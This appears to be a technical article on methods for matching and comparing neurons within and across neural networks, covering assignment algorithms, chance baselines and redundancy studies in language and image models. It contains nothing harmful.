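Suppose three neurons in one network, numbered 1 to 3, have these correlations with neurons X, Y and Z in another:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
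| **1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| **2** | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **3** | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The usual rules choose different pairs:

| Rule | Pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for 1, 2 and 3 | 1–X, 2–X, 3–Y | 0.82 |
| Best match for X, Y and Z | 1–X, 1–Y, 3–Z | 0.60 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1–X | 0.90 |
| One-to-one assignment | 1–Y, 2–X, 3–Z | 0.58 |

Best match pairs every neuron with its highest-scoring partner, and several neurons can share the same partner. This makes it a good way to look for duplicates inside a network, where three or more neurons may be copies of each other, but we have to exclude each neuron's perfect match with itself. Between networks, the result again depends on the direction of the search, and taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates similarity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden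 alignment* (2025) reduces this exaggeration by choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlations on another.

Two neurons are mutual nearest neighbours if each is the other's best match. Dravid and colleagues use this rule to find counterparts across models, and it suits that purpose because it leaves a neuron unmatched if its best match is more similar to another neuron. In the example, it discards 2–X despite a correlation of 0.85. If we only require each neuron to be among the other's top two, the rule accepts 1–X, 1–Y, 2–X and 3–Y, the four pairs with correlations of at least 0.70. Adding a threshold makes sense because two neurons with a correlation of 0.1 are mutual nearest neighbours if neither has a better match.

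### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment gives every neuron a different partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. Three neurons allow only six assignments, but the number grows far too fast to try them all in a real layer. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. It starts from costs, here 1 − $r$:

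$$\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.20&0.95\\0.15&0.80&0.95\\0.85&0.30&0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting the smallest entry of each row from that row, and then doing the same for each column, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10&0.25\\0&0.65&0.20\\0.55&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every assignment uses one entry from each row and column, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and don't change which is best. We now need three zeros in different rows and columns. There aren't any, because neurons 1 and 2 both have their only zero under X. The algorithm covers all the zeros with as few lines as possible, here the first column and the third row. It subtracts the smallest uncovered entry, 0.10, from all the uncovered ones and adds it where the lines cross:

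$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.15\\0&0.55&0.10\\0.65&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros at 1–Y, 2–X and 3–Z now form a complete assignment. Its correlations add up to 1.75, compared with 1.65 for the best assignment that keeps 1–X.

The assignment gives only one of neurons 1, 2 and 3 its best match (2–X), and it includes the nearly meaningless pair 3–Z. Li and colleagues suggest that this could happen in real networks if one network uses six neurons to represent faces and the other uses five, which leaves one of the six with an almost unrelated partner. One-to-one assignment is therefore a poor way to decide whether a particular neuron has a counterpart, unless we discard the weak pairs afterwards. It is more useful for putting one network's neurons in the same order as another's, for example before averaging the networks' weights, because every neuron then needs a place.

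For two layers of 4,096 neurons, the algorithm takes on the order of 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps. For all 98,304 neurons at once, it takes about 10<sup>15</sup>. That is still fewer than the operations needed for the correlations, but the algorithm needs the full table, and its steps are harder to run in parallel. If the layers differ in size, the algorithm leaves out the surplus neurons. Kutomanov acknowledges that adding important new neurons to one layer might then barely change the measured distance between the layers.

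### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams handle layers of different sizes by letting neurons divide their matches. Let the layers have $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons. Each neuron in the first has a supply of $1/N_x$, each neuron in the second must receive $1/N_y$, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The soft matching score is the highest average correlation that any such plan achieves:

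$$s=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

This is an optimal transport problem, the problem of moving goods from warehouses to customers at the lowest total cost. If the layers are the same size, no neuron's supply has to be divided in an optimal plan, so the result is the same as one-to-one assignment. For centred response vectors of length 1, the corresponding distance is $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. Unlike best match, it is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality.

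Khosla and Williams illustrate the advantage with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a third network that contains copies of all six neurons. Best match gives each small network a perfect score with the large one, which could wrongly suggest that the small ones resemble each other. Under soft matching, the three copies can absorb only half of a small network's supply and the rest goes to unrelated neurons, so the score is 0.5. This is sensible for comparing whole layers, but for finding individual counterparts, soft matching has the same weakness as one-to-one assignment, because the supply of every neuron must go somewhere, even if the neuron has no good match.

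In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) relax this requirement by letting some neurons remain unmatched. In their simulations, the method kept the correct matches despite added outliers. It can also rank neurons by how well they align with the other network, which is closer to what a search for counterparts needs.

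All of this assumes we know which layers to compare. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) computes a soft matching for every pair of layers, then uses the resulting costs in a second transport problem to determine how the layers correspond.

### Clustering

Families can have many members, so it makes sense to look for groups of neurons instead of pairs. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) cluster neurons in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, using 1 − |$r$| as the distance, so strongly negatively correlated neurons also count as similar. Their method starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one neuron in each, and merging stops when the smallest average exceeds a threshold.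 They applied the method to 9,984 units of BERT, using about 44,000 tokens. Like Wu and colleagues, they use "neurons" to mean the entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons.

Dalvi and colleagues describe the threshold as the maximum distance between any two members of a cluster, but averaging doesn't guarantee that. Suppose neurons P and Q have a correlation of 0.90, as do Q and R, while P and R have a correlation of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.3, P and Q merge first, at a distance of 0.10. R's average distance to the pair is (0.35 + 0.10)/2 = 0.225, so it joins them, even though P and R are 0.35 apart. Complete linkage, which uses the largest distance between members of two clusters, is safer for finding candidate duplicates because every pair in a cluster must be within the threshold.

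Single linkage, which merges clusters by the smallest distance between their members, may work better for finding families of related neurons. It can connect detectors for neighbouring angles into one chain even if the detectors at its ends never respond to the same image. It can also connect unrelated neurons through a few intermediate ones, so its clusters need checking by hand. Clustering also works across networks, and *Rosetta Neurons* clusters the highest correlations among several image models to find groups of matching neurons.

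## Telling a real match from chance

A search returns a nearest neighbour for every neuron, even if nothing in the other network resembles it. The top score is then just the highest of tens of thousands of chance similarities, and it can be surprisingly high. To judge a match, we need a chance baseline, the similarity the same search returns where no real correspondence exists.

### The best of many scores

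Suppose a neuron is unrelated to all $N$ neurons in another network, and we record everything on $T$ independent inputs. Each measured correlation then differs from zero only by luck. For large $T$, it roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt T$. The probability that a normal variable lies more than $x$ standard deviations above its mean falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among $N$ candidates we expect about one above $x$ when this probability is $1/N$, which gives $x=\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The largest chance correlation is therefore about

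$$r_{max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

For the 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is 4.8. The best chance correlation is about 0.48 for 100 inputs, 0.05 for 10,000 and 0.0005 for 100 million. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of inputs, since doubling $N$ only raises the correlation for 100 inputs from 0.48 to 0.49.

The approximation is slightly too high when $T$ is small. In *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, Zhang (2015) derived a sharper bound, $\sqrt{1-N^{-2/(T-2)}}$, which gives 0.46 for 100 inputs. This bound holds even if the candidates are correlated, as neurons in a layer usually are, but it assumes that the neuron we are matching has Gaussian activations.

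Combining several neurons raises the baseline further. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, describe a genetics example in which a standard method chose 25 out of 47,292 gene measurements to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people. The prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the real values. They point out that we should compare this with the best correlation that any 25 unrelated measurements could achieve. Their formula for independent candidates implies that with 98,304 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the best combination of five unrelated neurons reaches a correlation of about 0.10, twice that of the best single neuron. This affects methods like that of Li and colleagues, who predicted each neuron from a few neurons in another network.

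Ordinary significance tests let through many chance matches unless we correct them for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about 4,900 of 98,304 unrelated neurons would pass an uncorrected test. In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and an uncorrected analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that experiment, deliberately repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights and finds "significant" correlations between its activations and whether film reviews are positive.

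### Rare firing and neighbouring tokens

The formula assumes that every input provides new information about both neurons. If a neuron is almost always off, most inputs provide very little.

Suppose each neuron fires with equal strength on 10 out of 1 million tokens, chosen at random. The formula predicts a highest chance correlation of 0.005. But two such neurons that share a single token already have a correlation of about 0.1. Any given pair has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a token, so about ten of the 98,304 candidates will share one with our neuron. The highest chance correlation is therefore about 0.1, which the formula would predict for a sample of only 2,300 tokens. If firing strengths vary, and the shared token activates both neurons much more strongly than their other tokens do, the correlation can be close to 1.

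Neighbouring tokens are also often not independent observations. A neuron that responds to medical text may stay on for a whole article, so the article's hundreds of tokens amount to little more than one observation. Gurnee and colleagues cut their text into passages of 512 tokens. For neurons that stay at one level throughout a passage, 100 million tokens provide only about 195,000 independent inputs, and 10,000 tokens provide about 20.

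More generally, let $\rho_a(k)$ be the correlation between neuron $a$'s activations on tokens $k$ positions apart, and define $\rho_b(k)$ in the same way. A standard approximation for two unrelated neurons is

$$T_{eff}=\frac{T}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_a(k)\,\rho_b(k)}$$

If each neuron's activations have a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart and so on, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 9.5. If only one neuron's activations are correlated across tokens, the products of the two neurons' correlations are zero and the effective sample size doesn't shrink.

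With 100 million tokens, chance correlations are a minor concern except for the neurons that fire most rarely. But two neurons with different functions can really be correlated, for example because both fire more often in computer code. A larger sample makes the estimate of this correlation more precise but does not remove the correlation. We therefore need baselines that show where the similarity comes from.

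### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What changes | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly mixed neurons | Each candidate becomes a random combination of neurons from one layer | The match involves individual neurons, not just information that the layer contains in some form |
| Untrained networks | The weights return to random starting values | Training produced the match |
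| Misaligned inputs | One network's activations go with the wrong inputs | The neurons respond to the same inputs |
| Random directions | Random vectors replace the neurons or their weights | Neurons are more alike than arbitrary directions |

A score can beat one of these baselines but not another. The dead-salmon paper notes that the harder cases are effects large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

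Random directions are the simplest baseline for comparing weights. In GPT2-medium, a neuron's input weights form a vector with 1,024 entries. The cosine between this vector and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or 0.03, and the highest of 98,304 such cosines is about 0.15. A nearest neighbour with a weight cosine of 0.15 is therefore no evidence of similarity. Real weights don't point equally in all directions, though, so unrelated neurons can exceed this value. Random vectors with the same covariance as the real weights are a stricter baseline. Random directions can also be used to check descriptions of neurons, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

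### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues use randomly mixed neurons to correct each neuron's score. They first find the highest correlation between a neuron $i$ in one GPT-2 model and any neuron in another model $m$, trained from a different random starting point. Then they repeat the search with the neurons in $m$ replaced by mixtures. If each row of a table $\mathbf V$ holds the activations of one neuron in a layer, the mixtures are the rows of $\mathbf{RV}$, where $\mathbf R$ is a square matrix of random Gaussian numbers.

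A layer with 4,096 neurons yields 4,096 mixtures, so both searches have the same number of candidates and use the same tokens. The mixtures also contain the same information as the neurons, because $\mathbf R$ can be inverted. Subtracting the second result from the first thus removes much of the similarity that comes from luck or from broad patterns in the layer. Averaging over the set $M$ of other models gives the excess correlation:

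$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture.

Mixing reduces even a perfect match to a low score. Suppose the other model contains an exact copy of our neuron, and the 4,096 neurons in its layer are uncorrelated and equally variable. In a typical mixture, the copy accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance, so the mixture's correlation with our neuron is 1/64, or about 0.016. The best of 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.06. Real neurons are correlated with each other, which can raise the baseline.

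The following numbers are invented, but show the calculation for one neuron in model a and its best matches in models b to e:

| | b | c | d | e | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Best mixture | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The neuron's excess correlation is 0.56, so it counts as universal by the definition of Gurnee and colleagues, which requires a value above 0.5. They acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold". The cut-off is a judgment about how much similarity is enough, not a significance test, since with 100 million tokens even a correlation of 0.01 is unlikely to be luck for most neurons.

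Averaging over models could hide a neuron that matches well in three models and badly in the fourth. This seems uncommon, since the gap between a neuron's best and worst model is 0.05 on average, and 0.11 for the universal neurons.

Subtracting the baseline can also make a good match look weak. If a neuron's best mixtures have a correlation of 0.55 with it, its excess correlation cannot exceed 0.45, even if every other model contains an exact copy. This could happen when much of the layer follows the same thing as the neuron. It makes sense to also report the raw correlation and the baseline, so that readers can tell such a neuron from one that has no good match.

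### Untrained networks and misaligned inputs

Excess correlation doesn't show whether training produced a match, so Dravid and colleagues ran their search for mutual nearest neighbours on untrained networks. They found few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size, whereas it does after training.

Pairs of Pythia language models that differ only in their random seed have far more matching neurons after training than before. Before training, two models with 3,072 neurons each had 51 matches, and two with 98,304 neurons each had 106, so the number of matches only about doubled with 32 times as many neurons. After training, the counts were 517 and 5,178. If untrained networks are a fair guide to the number of accidental matches, about 10% of the matches in the smallest trained models are accidental, compared with about 2% in the largest.

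To test misaligned inputs, Dravid and colleagues took trained networks and shuffled the token positions of one before computing correlations. Each neuron kept the same activations, including any rare extreme ones, but they were no longer paired with the other network's activations on the same tokens. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no systematic growth. The matches in the real data therefore depend on the networks responding to the same inputs.

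The matching rule does not guarantee such low counts. If all the scores were independent noise, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour, or about 49,000 of 98,304. A pair matches if its score is the highest of the $2N-1$ scores in its row and column, which has probability $1/(2N-1)$, and there are $N^2$ pairs, so the expected number of matches is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. The scores in both baselines must therefore depend strongly on one another, presumably because a few neurons are the nearest neighbours of many others. Another measure or another pair of models could produce far more accidental matches, so every search needs its own baseline.

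Shuffling single tokens also breaks up the long runs of activity described earlier, which makes the baseline too low for neurons that stay on through whole passages. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that samples with this kind of grouping need restricted shuffles. For text, we can pair each passage with a different passage and keep the tokens within each one in order. Neurons that respond to a token's position will still match after this shuffle, because the tenth token of one passage lines up with the tenth token of another. This separates them from neurons that respond to content.

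The shuffled search must also include every step of the real one. If we report the best score from the real search, we need to compare it with the best score from each shuffle, not an average one. Gröger and colleagues showed this by comparing whole layers of two artificial models filled with random numbers. The highest similarity between any two layers rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, although the models had nothing in common. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated results, but applying the correction to the maximum itself removed the inflation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

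The correction can change a conclusion. Earlier studies had reported that language models become more similar to image models as they become more capable. When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to one common measure, linear CKA, the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based only on whether two models agree on which inputs are close neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

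### When random networks score well

Some popular scores barely differ between trained networks and random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the feature.

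In many settings, trained and random networks had similar average scores, especially in the larger models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were often similar too. A control experiment replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise at each occurrence, and the descriptions then did little better than guessing.

The control suggests that an autoencoder can find a feature for a word in an ordinary random network because the word enters as the same vector each time and the random layers preserve enough of this regularity. Such a feature is easy to describe but reveals nothing about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation by measuring how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, while features of random networks mostly stayed tied to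 one or a few tokens. They don't rule out that autoencoders learn more from trained networks, but they argue that high average scores don't prove it.

A related test randomises part of the autoencoder instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with one part frozen at random values did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones at predicting properties of text from five features.

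Matching neurons across networks seems to be a stricter test than describing features. Two random networks may both preserve the identity of a word, but they spread it over their neurons differently, so few individual neurons match. This would explain why Dravid and colleagues saw such a clear difference between trained and untrained networks. It also means a clear description of a matched neuron adds little evidence that training created it. The comparison with untrained networks matters most for neurons that respond to a single word.

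### Checking a set of matches

The easiest check is to choose each neuron's partner using one half of the probe inputs and measure their correlation on the other half. With 100 independent inputs in each half, if a partner was the best match only by luck, its correlation would typically drop from almost 0.5 to between −0.1 and 0.1. Each document should be kept entirely in one half, because tokens from the same document are too similar to count as new evidence.

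Both halves still come from the same kind of data, so the next step is to repeat the search on a different dataset and count how many pairs reappear. In the earlier comparison of real and generated images, some pairs did not reappear, even with tens of thousands of images.

Reporting the full distribution of best scores alongside the baseline's lets readers see how a different cut-off would change the results. It also gives a rough estimate of the share of false matches. Suppose 12,000 neurons have a best correlation above 0.3, compared with 3,000 in the baseline search. Up to a quarter of the matches at that cut-off could then be accidental. If the counts above 0.5 are 1,300 and 10, the share is below 1%. The estimate covers only the kinds of false match that the baseline reproduces, so a baseline with shuffled inputs can't show how many matches would also appear in untrained networks.

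Finally, someone should inspect the pairs, including a random sample from just above and just below the cut-off. The best pairs nearly always look convincing, but most matches may lie close to the cut-off, where mistakes are more likely. For each pair, the inputs on which the two neurons differ most in activation are more informative than the inputs that activate both strongly. Mixing in pairs from the baseline search, without telling the judges which are which, shows how often they see a resemblance that isn't there.

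## Finding duplicates and families inside one network

Searches within one network find many neurons that respond alike but few exact copies. Estimates of how much of a network is redundant range from about 5% to more than 90%. They vary partly because networks differ, and partly because some researchers count copies while others count anything the network can do without.

### Correlated units in language models

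The highest estimates come from Dalvi and colleagues, who in 2020 clustered the units of two language models, BERT and XLNet. These units are entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. The researchers kept one random unit from each cluster and trained simple classifiers on the kept units for 11 tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and judging sentiment. With a clustering threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

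This doesn't mean that 85% of the units are copies, because a threshold of 0.7 lets clusters merge when the correlations between their members average only 0.3. If two units have correlation *r*, the best linear fit of one to the other leaves a share 1 − *r*² of its variance unexplained, which is 2% for a correlation of 0.99, 19% for 0.9 and 91% for 0.3. The classifiers probably did well because they could combine information from the roughly 1,500 units that remained. Any 1,500 units might have been enough, so a random selection of the same size would be a useful comparison. The units were removed only from the classifiers' input, so BERT itself still used all of them.

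At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters lay within one layer or two adjacent layers. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that most redundancy is local. The residual stream may explain part of this. Apart from some rescaling, the 200th entry after layer 5 is the 200th entry after layer 4 plus layer 5's contribution. If that contribution is small, the two entries correlate strongly even if the two layers compute different things. An MLP neuron's value doesn't carry over from the previous layer in this way, so correlations between MLP neurons are better evidence of repetition.

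Besides the 105 neurons for the beginning-of-text token, Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among MLP neurons that respond to a single word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Some neurons that seem to duplicate each other can respond differently to different forms of the same word. A common word like "on" has four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a preceding space.

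Few of these neurons are duplicates when compared by their weights. GPT2-small has somewhat more redundancy of this kind than GPT2-medium. In both, neurons with close matches in other networks tend to have more similar partners in their own network too. Since such neurons are rare, Gurnee and colleagues think duplication may be a fairly small effect overall.

They offer five possible explanations for the near-duplicates. Two came up in the first section: the neurons may differ on rare inputs, or their independent errors may average out. The other three are:

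- Some neurons were useful earlier in training and are now leftovers.
- Dropout encouraged spare copies. However, these models applied it to the MLP layer's output and not to individual neurons.
- Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, encouraged the network to spread a function over several neurons.

The weight decay explanation is weaker than it looks, because a single ReLU neuron can replace two identical ones without changing the penalty. Suppose each of the two has input and output weights of length 1, so the penalty for the pair is 4. A single neuron has the same effect as the pair if we multiply both its input and its output weights by √2, and its penalty is also 2 + 2 = 4. Doubling only the output weights has the same effect too, but gives a higher penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. For GPT-2's GeLU neurons, this equivalence is approximate.

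We could choose between the two explanations from the first section by looking at the inputs on which two neurons disagree. These inputs should share a recognisable trigger, such as a word in another language, if one neuron has an extra rare feature, but should have no clear pattern if the neurons make independent errors.

### Why harmless pruning doesn't prove duplication

Researchers often find that a network works almost as well after pruning, which means removing some of its neurons. This is only weak evidence that the removed neurons were copies of others. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) showed that a unit can be prunable without being redundant, and vice versa. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if its activations are a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer.

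Their argument uses simple constructions. Take a neuron with activation *u* and output weight 2, and widen the network by adding a second neuron without changing what the network computes:

| Second neuron | Output weights | Redundant? | Prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 2 and 0 | Yes | Yes, the copy |
| Unrelated to the first | 2 and 0 | No | Yes, the second |
| Copy of the first | 51 and −49 | Yes | No |

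In the last case, the pair contributes 51*u* − 49*u* = 2*u*. Removing the second neuron leaves 51*u*, and removing the first leaves −49*u*, so either removal would ruin the output. A search that relied on pruning would miss these copies and wrongly flag the unrelated neuron in the second case.

Casper and colleagues then measured both properties in image classifiers whose widths ranged from a quarter to four times the standard. For prunability, they removed random units until 20% of the predicted labels changed. For redundancy, they counted the principal components, or directions of greatest variation, needed to capture 95% of the variance in a layer's activations, and treated the number of units beyond that count as redundant. In nearly all their experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. The same happened in networks that had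 memorised random labels, so these units do not show that a network has learned something general.

The starting weights affected which kind of spare capacity developed. In one set of AlexNet image classifiers, wider networks became much more robust to removal, while correlations between units rose only slightly. In another set, which differed only in how the weights were initialised, the correlations rose much more and the robustness much less. Measuring only one of these properties would have shown plenty of spare capacity in one set and little in the other.

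The redundancy count also includes much more than copies. If a layer has neurons with responses **p**, **q** and **p** + **q**, one of the three is redundant, even though no two are duplicates. The 5% tolerance can also cause neurons with low variance to be counted as redundant. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons, 90 with variance 1 and ten with variance 0.1. Capturing 95% of the variance takes 87 components, so the method would count 13 neurons as redundant, including all ten with low variance.

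### Copies of a whole representation

Redundancy can also exist between groups of neurons. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers and switched off the rest without retraining. When the subset was above a certain size, the network classified the training images almost perfectly. Linear regression from the subset also predicted the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were uncorrelated noise.

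Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. A clone needed about 50 neurons on a simple task with handwritten digits, 100 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 200 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons, enough for roughly five to ten clones each. As the researchers kept more neurons, the excess test error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number kept. Averaging independent measurements reduces error at the same rate, so this supports the idea that neurons can make independent errors that cancel out.

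Any large enough random subset of a layer's neurons is a clone, so its neurons need not have individual twins elsewhere in the layer. Suppose that every neuron in a layer of 512 is a random mixture of the same 12 signals. A hundred of them would be more than enough to recover all the signals, and we could discard the rest. But a typical neuron's correlation with its nearest neighbour would be only about 0.75, and even that would be due to chance. The chance baseline with randomly mixed neurons would show this, because the mixtures would match about as well as the original neurons.

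Clones appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and made no errors on the training images. A version of ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer still misclassified about 8% of the ImageNet training images, and Doimo and colleagues found no clones in it. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay had only a modest effect on their counts. The two results are compatible because a layer can contain many linearly dependent units without splitting into interchangeable groups.

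### Neurons that affect the same tokens

Another way to look for groups is to select neurons by their effect on the output and then check whether they also respond alike. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) did this for rare words in *Emergent Specialization*. They fixed each neuron in the last MLP layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models at its average activation, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions of rare tokens changed. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% of the neurons had a much larger effect than the rest, some raising the probability of rare tokens and others lowering it.

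The paper's measurements only partly support its description of these neurons as a coordinated group that fires together. In the main text, the average cosine similarity between their response vectors is 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. In the appendix, the average correlations within the groups are between 0.004 and 0.052, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons, and in GPT2-large both groups score slightly below the random one. If both measures were computed on the same activations, most of the cosine similarity must come from the neurons' average activations, which correlation subtracts, and neurons can have similar averages without firing on the same tokens.

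Later that year, the same researchers revised their interpretation in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025). They connected the rare-token neurons in a graph, with stronger links between neurons that share more mutual information, and computed its modularity. Modularity measures how much of the total link strength falls within groups, beyond the amount expected from random links. It was 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for randomly chosen neurons. The difference was statistically significant in only one of five models, so they concluded that the rare-token neurons are distributed and don't form clusters.

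That conclusion is too strong. Rare-token neurons had the higher score in all five models, often about twice as high. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, rare-token neurons would score higher in all five only about 3% of the time. A non-significant result in a single model may only mean the test was too weak to detect the clustering.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, linked neurons by their correlations and found clearer evidence against clusters. In GPT2-XL, modularity was 0.07 to 0.11 for rare-token neurons and 0.09 for random ones, and Pythia-410M gave a similar result. But the group with unusually large effects contained only 15 to 20 neurons, so the test could have missed moderate clustering. The result for GPT2-XL also depended on the measure, as the version with mutual information had given 0.27 against 0.18. These neurons don't seem to be copies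 of one another, because their responses are at most weakly related even though they have similar effects on the output.

### Families related by a transformation

Some neurons do the same job on different inputs, like the curve detectors for different angles. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also describe mirrored detectors in InceptionV1. One set of neurons responds to dog heads facing left and another to those facing right. The two sets develop in parallel over several layers and inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to detect a head facing either way. The left and right detectors are related but not duplicates, because the network would lose information if we merged them.

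Plain correlation misses this relationship. Suppose the probe inputs are four photographs and their mirror images. A detector for left-facing heads might respond (4, 3, 0, 0) to the photographs and (0, 0, 0, 0) to the mirror images, while the detector for right-facing heads responds (0, 0, 0, 0) to the photographs and (4, 3, 0, 0) to the mirror images. Their correlation is −0.32. If we flip every image before showing it to the right-facing detector, its response vector becomes (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the same as the left-facing detector's, and the correlation is 1.

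In general, we can choose a transformation $T$, such as a flip or a rotation by 30°, and compute

$$r_T(a,b)=r\big((a(x_1),\dots,a(x_m)),\;(b(Tx_1),\dots,b(Tx_m))\big)$$

For curve detectors, we would repeat this at many angles. The angle with the highest correlation shows how the two neurons are related. In a convolutional network, the transformation also moves features to other positions, so we have to flip or rotate the activation map back before comparing it.

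Each transformation requires another run of the network, and trying more of them raises the best score that chance can produce. By the earlier formula, that score is 0.48 with 98,304 candidates and 100 independent inputs, and searching over 24 angles raises it to 0.54. The baseline search should therefore try the same transformations. Comparing each neuron with its own transformed responses also helps, since a circle detector will match itself at every angle.

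Comparing weights is harder. In the first layer of an image network, we can rotate one neuron's grid of input weights and compare it with another's. In later layers, a detector for right-facing heads takes input from detectors for right-facing snouts, while its mirror image takes input from detectors for left-facing snouts. So we have to match the families in earlier layers first, then swap the corresponding weights before comparing them.

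Text has fewer natural transformations, but one is a shift by one token. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds when the previous token contains a comma. They repeated their tests for single-token neurons with the labels shifted by one position and found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Correlating one neuron's activations with another's on the next token would link a neuron that responds to commas with one that responds to tokens after commas.

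In GPT-2, the neurons in other families are related by replacing part of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to individual letters and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with them. The ones with close matches in other networks covered 18 of the 26 letters. They also found neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. We could search for such families by replacing "Toronto" with "Osaka", for example, but the substitution is less exact than a rotation because the surrounding text may no longer make sense.

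Some neurons are related by having opposite effects. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that makes the model's next-token predictions less certain and another, in the layer before, that makes them more certain. Their output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.89. Searching by the absolute value of the cosine would find this pair, which a search for high cosines would miss.

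### Repeated work that doesn't look alike

A network could also solve the same problem twice, with no simple transformation relating the two solutions. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often leads to this. They study small networks that each draw one picture, taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input and giving the pixel's colour as output. Since the pixels are the only inputs, a neuron's response vector over all of them captures its entire function, and we can display that vector as an image.

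One of the networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The two outputs look identical. In the evolved network, the neurons' images are mostly symmetric from the early layers on, and some correspond to recognisable parts such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

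Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, it distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it.

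They describe the trained network as having "two uncorrelated yet entangled pathways" for the two sides of the skull. They infer this from the effects of changing the weights and don't report correlations between neurons. If they are right, plain correlation would miss the repetition. A comparison with mirrored images might miss it too, because the two pathways can build similar halves from dissimilar parts.

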